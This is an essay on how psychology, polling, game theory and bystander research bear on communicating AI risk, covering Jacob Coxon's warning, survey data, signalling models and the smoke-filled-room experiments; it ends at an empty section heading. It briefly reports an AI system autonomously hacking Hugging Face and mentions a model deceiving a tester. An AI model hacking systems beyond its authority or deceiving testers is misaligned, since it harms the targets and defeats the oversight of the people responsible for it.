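# How human psychology and group behaviour shape decisions about communicating AI risk

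## Audiences, dangers and the choices a speaker faces

Communicating AI risk means telling other people that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, usually in the hope that they will believe it, support a remedy or act themselves. Researchers, AI company staff, campaigners, journalists and politicians all do this, and their messages range from a remark to a colleague to a resignation notice that millions read. Scholars have studied similar problems in medicine, pollution and natural disasters for decades. AI adds further difficulties because the gravest danger has never happened, specialists disagree about how likely it is, and many of the people best placed to judge it earn their living by building the technology.

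### From job losses to extinction

The phrase "AI risk" covers harms of very different sizes. Some have arrived or are close, such as lost jobs, fraud with cloned voices, the effects of chatbots on children, and computer break-ins. People could also use AI deliberately to attack others on a large scale. Loss of control is a separate worry, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. At worst, this would end in human extinction.

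*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important would count. People half-jokingly call their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe their *p(doom)*. The number is convenient but imprecise. Speakers seldom give a date or say whether their figure assumes efforts to prevent the catastrophe, so two people who both answer 10% may hold quite different views.

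Informed people disagree widely about this last danger. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that rogue AI could destroy civilisation, the Wall Street Journal covered the reaction in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Its reporters called the view that AI *will* lead to extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. They added that even some experts who think AI could destroy humanity consider this improbable and preventable. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at the other end of the range. "Fringe" here refers to near-certainty of extinction, so someone who puts the chance at 5% is far from the fringe view and may still want drastic measures.

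People disagree partly about what to infer from present systems. An investor who coaches start-up executives told the reporters that none of the dozen or so chief executives he spoke with at one event took the threat to humanity seriously. He said they see AI's blunders up close and find existential fears far-fetched. Yet leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems were by then calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

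After choosing a danger, a speaker has to *frame* it, which means choosing which aspects to stress and in what terms, without changing the facts. For example, in the summer of 2026 the public learned that an OpenAI system had autonomously hacked the company Hugging Face. A speaker can present that as a security failure at one firm or as an early case of a machine acting beyond its makers' control.

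### Who is listening

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, uses a scheme that the scholar Palmlund devised for climate change. The scheme groups people by whether they bear a risk, generate it, study it, arbitrate over it, speak for those who bear it, or spread information about it. For AI, the general public mostly bears the risk, officials arbitrate, staff of AI companies generate it and researchers study it. The scheme fits AI only loosely, because many company staff are also researchers and extinction would affect everyone. It still helps explain why the same sentence can have different effects on different listeners.

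To most of the public, the claim that AI could end humanity is startling news with no obvious next step. After Coxon's warning, two parents at a field hockey game in New Jersey asked Representative Josh Gottheimer what was going on. Passing the claim along also affects a person's standing with others. A counsellor in Detroit sent a clip of Coxon to her group chats to argue that people should use AI less. A few friends agreed, and others, she said, think of her as the weird friend.

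Officials who hear from the public about AI risk face a demand for action and also learn what worries voters. Many people sent the article to Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, and asked what Congress was doing. He took this as a sign that worry about AI ending humanity had crossed a threshold and that the country needed rules. Officials also have little time and need evidence they can defend to others, so the Forum overview recommends a short policy brief with technical detail in an appendix.

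A colleague at an AI company hears the same statement about AI risk as a judgement on the work they share with the speaker. If the statement is true, the colleague has to consider whether to raise the matter internally, refuse a task or leave. Few outsiders can act so directly, and few speakers risk as much as someone who says this to a colleague.

Researchers will treat a one-sentence warning about AI risk as a claim to test. They will ask how the harm would happen, how likely it is and what evidence supports it, but a single sentence leaves all of this out. A vivid version that holds a television audience's attention may damage the speaker's credibility with researchers.

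A speaker who addresses one audience in public cannot keep others from hearing. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views, and the warning reached people neither could have had in mind. A compliance-software executive said about half his customers brought up anxieties about AI in that week's calls. Palisade Research, an AI safety research non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several individual donations, including one of $40,000. Allies of the Trump administration and the tech industry suspected a coordinated campaign for favourable regulation, but Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

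### What people already think

Speakers can no longer assume that the public is complacent about AI, at least in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in October asked whether AI is good or bad for society, and 57% said bad while 42% said good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Many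 people evidently have both feelings and will lean one way if pressed.

The upward trend is clearer. Concern in Pew's series was 37% in 2021, though Pew worded the question slightly differently then. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), most of the rise among people over 30 came in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 has kept rising and is now 55%.

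An Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar 63% for February, with another 16% choosing "not sure", so general attitudes barely shifted despite the many warnings in September.

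Answers to questions about human survival vary much more. The figure speakers quote most readily is 73% concerned, from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, Politico commissioned a question with graded answers, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Axios's *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports an older survey by a think tank that favours caution about AI.

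| Poll | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 (Axios) | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | About 75% of Democrats and of Republicans said yes |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
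| Politico, September 2026 (The Blaze) | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

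These results are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about an event and still think it improbable. But a speaker who cites the 73% as the share of Americans who *expect* catastrophe overstates that share by a factor of more than two. The September alarm didn't produce the 73% either, since about as many voters gave a similar answer in 2023.

Extinction also ranks low among the dangers people see in AI. In the October Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% for greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% named humans using AI to do harm and 33% named autonomous AI agents.

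Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. The Latvian news site bb.lv reports in *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026) that 55% of EU citizens expect AI to change everyday life for the better over the next 20 years, while 35% expect the opposite. Yet 66% of Europeans in a survey for the European Commission thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Familiarity with AI evidently does not remove the worry. A speaker who takes an American message abroad may meet listeners who are already hopeful about AI.

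### Concern and salience

People may tell a pollster they are concerned about AI, but the issue has low *salience*, meaning that it doesn't readily come to mind unprompted and weighs little against other issues. The more a question makes people choose between issues, the less weight they give AI.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked voters to rate each of 16 issues separately. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. In The Argument's poll, where voters could pick only two top issues, 6% picked AI. Gallup (2026) gives respondents no list and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts 1% of September's answers under "advancement of computers/technology", a category wider than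 AI. Respondents could name more than one problem, and 30% named the government or poor leadership. Some worry about AI may be counted under other categories, such as jobs, but that category also drew only 1%.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without placing AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who both thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Most of the 6% who ranked AI in their top two must therefore have had some other reason, such as work. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. The headline overstates the result by saying voters "don't care", since a voter can fear extinction and still put the rent first. The poll also predates September. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that convincing people of the danger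 will by itself make them act on it.

Data centres fit Jain's explanation. They are a nearby and visible part of AI, and 61% of voters in Pew's survey dislike it when political leaders support building them in their area, while 8% like it.

Low salience also makes people's opinions about AI less firm. Eileen Yam of Pew told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so her team words its questions carefully and often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions, about a fifth of respondents choose that answer.

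### Three aims and five choices

A speaker may want listeners to hold accurate beliefs, support a policy, or act. These aims require different messages and sometimes conflict.

Informing people accurately can make some of them less alarmed. If most experts are right that extinction is improbable, a speaker who aims only to inform has to reassure the 17% who told Politico's pollsters it was almost certain, as well as alert those who have never considered it. The message also has to include the uncertainty and disagreement about the risk.

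Much of the public already supports regulating AI. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. But people do not treat the issue as a priority or agree on a particular measure. Here too, answers depend on the options offered. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of pausing development and 31% in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for slower development could each claim public support, so a message aimed at policy needs to specify which measure it supports.

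Action is the most demanding thing a speaker can seek from listeners, who need something to do and the ability to do it. The Forum overview warns against goals as vague as "inform people about AI risk" and suggests tying the information to a definite step, such as a choice of career, for people in a position to take it. It compares informing people who cannot act to running a vaccination campaign for people who cannot afford the vaccine. Perfect leaflets will not help them, and moralising ones shift blame onto those with the least power. The overview draws mostly on government and medical practice, so its advice is a starting point for communicating AI risk, not proof of what works. But the problem it describes is easy to find. A truck driver in Minnesota, worried about self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

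A speaker who has an audience and an aim in mind still has five choices to make. The first is whether to speak at all, which is a real question for anyone whose job or reputation is at stake. The second is which danger to name, which researchers have studied with message tests. The third is how much fear to raise and how much hope to offer with it, and the fourth is how forcefully to put the case. The fifth is who should deliver the message, since the wrong messenger can make a sound message fail in a country where 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Making these choices well takes more than knowing the facts about AI, because the result of each depends on what other speakers do and how listeners react.

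## What game theory settles and what depends on people's reactions

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. To build a game, an analyst lists the people involved, what each can do, what each knows, and a number, called the *payoff*, for how much each would like each possible outcome. The analyst then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Game theory suits warnings because a speaker wonders who will believe the warning and listeners wonder why the speaker is giving it.

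Several simple models lead to firm and sometimes surprising conclusions, but using any of them to make a prediction about a particular warning requires facts about the people who give and hear it.

### When words cost nothing

*Cheap talk* is a message that is free to send and binds no one. Most warnings about AI are cheap talk, including a p(doom) offered in an interview. As a lecturer in a 2025 course on MIT OpenCourseWare points out, a firm that asks applicants whether they are good employees will hear yes from all of them. The answers therefore don't help the firm choose. People can rely on cheap talk when their interests coincide completely.

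Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case where a speaker's and a listener's interests only partly align. The speaker, who knows more, sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the speaker can credibly convey a range that contains the truth, but not the exact truth.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener wants a response that matches it, so 0.5 for a danger of 0.5. The speaker always wants a response 0.1 higher, perhaps because they believe people do too little. Each loses the square of the distance between the response they want and the one they get. The listener can't rely on exact figures from this speaker. If the listener took them at face value, a speaker who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, and the speaker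 would then add more.

Two coarse messages can work: "below *c*" and "above *c*", for some cut-off *c*. A listener who hears "below *c*" knows only that the danger lies between 0 and *c*, and does best to respond at the midpoint, *c*/2. After "above *c*" the best response is (1 + *c*)/2. A speaker who sees a danger of exactly *c* must find the two responses equally good, since otherwise speakers just to one side of the cut-off would switch messages. That speaker wants a response of *c* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

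*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.3. The listener responds with either 0.15 or 0.65. The speaker at the cut-off would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message does not fit on the scale. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the bias. Three ranges would have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 and so exceed the whole scale. A speaker who has seen a danger of 0.9 therefore cannot get this listener to distinguish it from 0.5.

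This also hurts the speaker, whose average loss is about four times what it would be if they were bound to report the exact truth.

Using the model requires knowing the speaker's bias. The cut-off is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so a bias of 0.2 moves it down to 0.1, and at 0.25 the listener ignores everything the speaker says. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages. The textbook version assumes both sides know the bias, but in practice listeners have to guess it, and they respond according to their guess. If they think an unbiased speaker has a bias of 0.1, they will still respond at 0.15 or 0.65, so a speaker who sees a danger of 0.9 can get a response of at most 0.65. Claiming to be unbiased does not help, because that is cheap talk too.

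People can also disagree about the direction of the bias. Someone who sees talk of dangerous AI as advertising for powerful products will expect an AI company's employee to exaggerate the risk, while someone who thinks first of the employee's salary will expect the employee to play it down, and may take the same warning as an understatement.

Knowing the speaker's bias is not enough to predict what happens. Sobel and Crawford's theorem, as stated in lecture slides from Columbia University, guarantees an equilibrium for every number of messages from one up to the maximum. In the one-message equilibrium, listeners pay no attention, so the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, and nobody gains by being the first to change.

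Speakers can escape some of these limits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with models in which listeners can verify information, so a speaker can withhold it but cannot lie. A test of an AI system that outsiders can rerun fits the second kind of model. Listeners who can check a claim need not estimate the speaker's bias, although they may still wonder which other tests the speaker left out. Kartik studies the case in between, where a speaker can lie but is hurt by doing so, for example because the speaker has a conscience or fears exposure. The speaker can then convey more of the truth than with cheap talk, and how much more depends on how much listeners think lying would hurt the speaker.

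### Giving something up

A *costly signal* is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea for job markets. Employers can treat a difficult qualification as evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get.

When someone warns of a danger, the public has to judge whether the speaker sincerely believes in it. Suppose an employee of an AI company gains 10 units of satisfaction from being believed, whether sincere or not. A sincere employee loses 6 units by resigning, because the work has already become hard to live with, while an insincere one loses 15, because they would have enjoyed the job for years. Only the sincere employee resigns, so the public can rightly treat a resignation as proof of belief.

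Small changes in the costs undo this. If a rival firm has a well-paid job waiting, resigning may cost the insincere employee only 8. Both kinds of employee then resign, and the public can't tell them apart. If unvested shares raise the sincere employee's cost to 12, neither resigns, and the lack of resignations isn't evidence that the staff are calm. In general, an act distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones when it costs the sincere less than they gain from being believed, and costs the insincere more than they would gain.

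A large sacrifice is therefore not enough by itself. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik distinguishes signals of Spence's kind from "burning money", where the sacrifice is the same whatever the speaker privately knows. An equal sacrifice can separate speakers only if one of them gains more from being believed. For example, a sacrifice of 8 is worthwhile for a speaker who would gain 10 but not for one who would gain 5, so it separates them, but it can't if both would gain 10.

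When someone leaves a job and warns about AI, the strength of the signal depends on what listeners think that person gave up. Anyone judging a departure such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic has to guess at salary, shares and other offers. A speaker can reduce the guesswork by disclosing these, preferably in a form that others can check. Even a perfect signal shows only that the speaker believes the warning, because people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief.

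### Waiting for others

People do not always act on their beliefs, partly because many acts are safer when others join in. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for that person and they join in. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model for strikes, voting and the adoption of new technologies. It also applies to staff deciding whether to sign an open letter.

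Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need to see at least two people act first. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

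If *r* is the share of people who have acted so far, the share who will have acted by the next step is *F*(*r*), the proportion whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, as one might expect in an ordinary population. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually rose to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumped to nearly 100. He could find no sociological explanation for the jump, which comes entirely from the arithmetic.

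Knowing the thresholds is still not enough to predict what a crowd will do, because people give more weight to some people's behaviour than to others'. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have acted. If this person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the apparent share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with the even spread of thresholds, more than half will produce one rioter or none.

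Real groups may be less sensitive than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individuals' behaviour in the model makes the group less sensitive to small differences in its make-up, and so easier to predict. In the altered crowd, somebody with a threshold of 2 will sooner or later act on a whim after seeing only one other person act, which closes the gap.

The model takes thresholds as given, and Granovetter said he was not trying to explain where people's preferences come from. A warning may work by lowering thresholds, but the model has no formula for that effect.

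### Two stable outcomes

Granovetter's altered crowd stops at one rioter, but if all 100 people were already rioting, none of them would want to stop, since each would see 99 others rioting. The same people with the same preferences can settle in either state. Games like this are called *coordination games*, and payoffs alone do not determine which outcome a group reaches.

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) used a version small enough to work out by hand. Each of five people holds 7 points and either keeps them or invests them. An investor receives one point for every person who invests, plus a quality score between 0 and 5 that investors cannot see and that averages 2.5. If all five invest, each can expect 7.5 points, which is better than keeping the 7, but someone who invests alone can expect only 3.5. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do. In the first round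 51% of people invested, too few for investing to beat keeping the points, and by the tenth round 25% did. The rules had not changed, but people had learned to expect few others to invest.

Efforts to slow AI development may have this structure, if each company or country would prefer to slow down provided that enough others did. The structure is different if a company would rather race ahead while its rivals slow down, and assuring that company that the others will slow down won't persuade it to join them.

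In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) tested whether words alone can shift a group from the worse outcome to the better one. Students in Cleveland and Barcelona played a harsher game, in which one member's low effort limited everyone's bonus. Four "employees" each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each earned 200 points, minus 5 for every unit of their own effort, plus a bonus for every unit of the *lowest* effort in the group. With the bonus at 6 points per unit, everyone earned 240 if all chose 40, and 200 if all chose 0. Someone who went from 0 to 10 alone fell to 150. The move was worth the risk only if there was at least a five-in-six chance that all three colleagues would make it in the same round.

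After ten rounds, 77 of 86 groups were stuck at zero. In most groups, a manager then set the bonus and, in some, could also type messages to the employees. Over the next 20 rounds, the lowest effort in each group averaged 4.2 when the manager could not send messages, 12.7 when the manager could, and 20.1 when employees could also write back. Bonuses were similar in all three conditions, but the managers chose them, so the comparison does not hold payoffs strictly fixed.

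Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014), in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, closed that gap. They put 295 students into groups of five, let the lowest effort in each group fall to zero, and then set the bonus themselves, either leaving it at 6 or raising it to 10. In some groups, one of the five members was a leader whose only special power was to send a message before each round. The lowest effort in the final six rounds was as follows.

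| Leader | Bonus unchanged | Bonus raised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 |
| Picked at random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected by the group | 25.5 | 38.7 |

The left-hand column matters most. The payoffs were the same in all three rows, and the leader knew nothing about the game that the others did not. Strictly, game theory allows the messages to have no effect, since every effort level remains an equilibrium whatever anyone types. The leader's messages also raised effort more than the higher bonus did. The gap between elected and randomly chosen leaders is less certain, because it was significant only at the 10% level.

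Brandts and Cooper had assistants sort every message by content and compared what happened after each kind. The managers whose messages helped used plain words. They asked for effort, ideally naming the number they wanted, said that everyone would gain, and mentioned the bonus as if it were generous, though it did not need to be. The published version, Brandts and Cooper (2007), gives the same advice. A request for effort was associated with a 33% rise in the manager's profit in the same round, while raising the bonus reduced profit slightly. Pointing out the shared benefit helped mainly the first time, and promises to reward effort in the next round had no measurable immediate effect. One employee, whose manager had been changing the bonus without sending any messages, wrote, "Send us some messages". The manager did, and effort rose.

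In the later experiment, successful leaders also told people to choose 40 and explained why. One reminded the group that 40 hours meant "the max amount of cash in each of our pockets". Elected leaders sent more such messages, and once Brandts and colleagues allowed for this, the advantage of being elected disappeared. Followers did not respond more strongly to the same words from an elected leader.

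These findings about wording are weaker than the finding that talk helps. The experimenters randomly chose who could send messages, but the leaders chose what to write, and leaders who write well may differ in other ways. Talk also fails fairly often. In 9 of the 27 groups whose manager could send messages in the first experiment, effort stayed at the lowest level throughout the last five rounds. When managers could send messages, Barcelona groups averaged 4.9 and Cleveland groups 15.4, apparently because the managers wrote differently.

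A public warning differs from all of this because the speaker usually knows, or claims to know, something the audience does not. Cooper, Hamman and Weber added this to the investment game. After the first ten rounds, an adviser received a usually accurate reading of the quality score and told the group whether to invest. The adviser could recommend either without penalty, and earned the most from full investment even at a quality of 1, where investors were bound to lose. Even so, the advice carried information. Without it, groups had invested about as much when quality was poor as when it was better, but with it, an average of 0.8 people invested at the two lowest scores and 2.9 at the rest.

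In groups with a history of low investment, advisers who kept quiet about opportunities that would have benefited only themselves were more than twice as likely as other advisers to earn above the median. Groups that followed bad advice became wary. When an adviser moved to a new group that could see the old record, that group also followed less readily if the record was poor. Cooper and colleagues explain this in terms of *social credibility*, which means that a listener trusts the adviser and expects the other listeners to do so too. In another version, investors saw the same reading as the adviser, so the advice gave them no new information about quality. They still responded strongly to it, evidently because it helped them predict what the others would do.

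How much talk achieves depends on the game people are playing. *Effective leadership across economic contexts* (Cooper, d'Adda and Weber, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of three workers did the same task under different pay rules, with or without a leader who could write to them. The leader's messages had a large average effect on output when pay depended on the lowest producer, but not a large one when workers shared the proceeds equally or competed for a prize. This fits the idea that a leader's words help most when people are willing to act but doubt that others will, and help less when people would rather let others do the work.

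### Feelings inside the payoffs

Game theory can account for psychology as well as cool calculation, because payoffs don't have to be money. If people care about fairness, dread the future or hate letting a friend down, an analyst can include that in the payoffs and solve the game as before.

Behavioural game theory does this with patterns observed in experiments with real players. The 2024 experiment on pay rules is based on a model of this kind. A worker's satisfaction is their own pay, minus the cost of effort, plus *G* times the combined pay of their two colleagues, where *G* measures how much the worker cares about them. When the three share the proceeds equally, each extra unit of output brings the worker a third of its value. A selfish worker, with *G* at zero, weighs only that third against the effort. A worker with *G* at one half acts as if the reward were two thirds, and a worker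 with *G* at one acts as if it were the full value, three times the selfish worker's incentive. Researchers have to measure *G* in real people because it can't be deduced from the formula.

*Psychological game theory* also lets payoffs depend on beliefs, including beliefs about what other people expect. Guilt is the standard example. Suppose signing an open letter would cause an employee 3 units of trouble, and not signing would cause her guilt equal to 5 times the probability she thinks her colleagues placed on her signing. If she thinks they were certain she would sign, her guilt from not signing would be 5, so she signs. If she thinks they never expected it, she would feel no guilt, so she doesn't sign. She is indifferent if she thinks they put the chance at 60%. Both signing and not signing can be stable outcomes, because in each case her colleagues' expectation turns out to be right.

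With guilt in the model, the same person, with the same conscience, can settle into either signing or not signing. The analyst then has to measure two more quantities, the strength of her guilt and her estimate of what others expect. A model that included a leader's visible anger or calm would likewise require a measure of how strongly those displays affect the people watching.

Psychological measurements also need a model before they can predict what a group will do. A psychologist who had measured every person's threshold in Granovetter's square exactly would still have to work through the chain of who joins after whom to know whether a riot would follow. The average threshold would mislead them, since the two crowds had practically the same average but different outcomes. The working distinction is between a model's structure, which shows what follows from what, and the quantities that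 go into it, which come only from observing people, and game theorists and psychologists need both.

Some of those quantities also change in response to what the speaker says. The cheap-talk model takes the bias that listeners attribute to a speaker as an input, but the investment experiment shows that this attributed bias depends on the speaker's earlier advice. A campaign may also change how much people trust the speaker, so a survey of trust taken beforehand may be out of date by the end.

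### Choosing without the measurements

For most warnings about AI, nobody has measured the attributed bias, the thresholds or the strength of anyone's guilt. A speaker must still decide what to do, and can use the models to see which missing measurements would change the decision.

Sometimes a rough estimate of the bias is enough to decide how to communicate. In the cheap-talk example, a speaker can convey at most two distinct messages when the bias is between about 0.08 and 0.25. A speaker who knows only that listeners suspect a moderate slant can therefore conclude that they will not distinguish fine gradations of alarm, and that evidence they can check would be a better use of effort. The speaker still does not know the exact cut-off between the two messages, which falls from 0.33 to 0 as the bias rises across that range, but this decision does not depend on it.

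In other cases no realistic survey would help. If thresholds in a group of 100 average 25, about four people end up acting when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly everyone does when it is 13. People cannot report their own thresholds that precisely, particularly for a situation they have never been in, so an organiser who confidently predicts how many colleagues will sign a letter is guessing. It makes more sense to plan for both results, or to change the situation so that the thresholds matter less, for instance by keeping names private until enough people have signed.

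Choosing the model is also a matter of judgement, and probably the biggest one. An audience may stay silent for different reasons, which call for different responses. If people doubt the speaker's motives, checkable evidence or a visible sacrifice addresses that doubt. If they believe the speaker but are waiting for others to join them, they need to hear what the others will do. If they hope someone else will act so that they don't have to, their incentives need to change. Asking a few members of the audience why they have not acted is a crude test, but it takes little effort and can rule out the wrong remedy.

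Such a judgement should treat the laboratory results as a first guess. The students knew the payoffs exactly, played in groups of four or five, and saw the result after every round, whereas people who hear that AI may cause a catastrophe dispute the payoffs, number in the millions and may get no second round. The finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory is that a request works better when it names the act and explains why everyone gains from it. There is no reason to expect an effect of the same size, so a campaigner would have no basis for promising a funder a 33% improvement.

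## Whether to speak when others stay silent

People who notice a possible danger often check how others are reacting before they say anything. If everyone does this at once, each person sees that the others look calm and takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong. A group can therefore ignore a danger that most of its members have noticed. Someone thinking of raising AI risk at work has to judge whether colleagues are quiet because they disagree or because they are waiting too.

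### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known test of how other people's silence affects whether someone reports a possible danger. They let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Among students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore it, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%.

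Only three of the 24 people in the eight groups of three reported the smoke, and only one did so in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant. If each person had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting as people on their own, about 98% of groups would have raised the alarm. Only 38% did. Although that figure is imprecise with so few groups, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

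Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, quotes Latané and Darley's account of interviewing the silent participants afterwards. All of them said they had decided there was no fire, and none described being frightened but keeping quiet. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

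The presence of others can also hold people back when they can't see one another. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report the seizure. They couldn't have been copying anyone's calm expression, because they couldn't see the other listeners. Darley and Latané attributed the delay to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less need to act because somebody else could.

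### When the emergency is clear

Later research supports the basic finding but is less bleak. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

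In one of Fischer's own experiments, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. The greater danger barely changed how often people who were alone helped, but it almost removed the effect of having someone else there.

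*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about a tenth. But on average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues note that their study can't show whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. The chance that at least one person helps can rise with the size of the crowd even if each person becomes less likely to act.

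The evidence on danger is not fully consistent. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, an overview of research on digital recordings, mentions a camera study by Lindegaard and colleagues that found no link between how dangerous an incident was and whether bystanders intervened. This may be compatible with Fischer's results if recognising an emergency matters more than its severity, since anyone on the street can see that two men are fighting. Fischer and colleagues similarly suggest that people help more in dangerous emergencies because they recognise them faster and more clearly.

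Most evidence of AI risk is more like the smoke that filled the students' room than like a street fight, because it builds up over years and people can explain each sign away. An engineer who sees a model deceive a tester can call it a bug, just as the students called the smoke steam. The studies of clear emergencies therefore give little reason to expect that people will speak up about AI in time.

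### No fire alarm

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on the smoke experiment in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can.

Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, and he thought smoke coming from under a door was stronger evidence of one. Yet people leave when an alarm rings and stay where they are when they see smoke. In his view, people who see smoke are afraid of looking panicky, so they try to look calm while watching others do the same. When an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

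Yudkowsky then compared the subjects in the smoke-filled room to people who are uneasy about AI, who tell themselves they will act once the danger is obvious and expect some breakthrough to make it so. He predicted that no such moment would come and that worrying about AGI would still feel embarrassing until it arrived, so people who wait for permission to react will wait until it is too late. He concluded that they should act while still uncertain, because their inaction comes from a quirk of social behaviour and not from weighing the evidence.

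### Grace's reply

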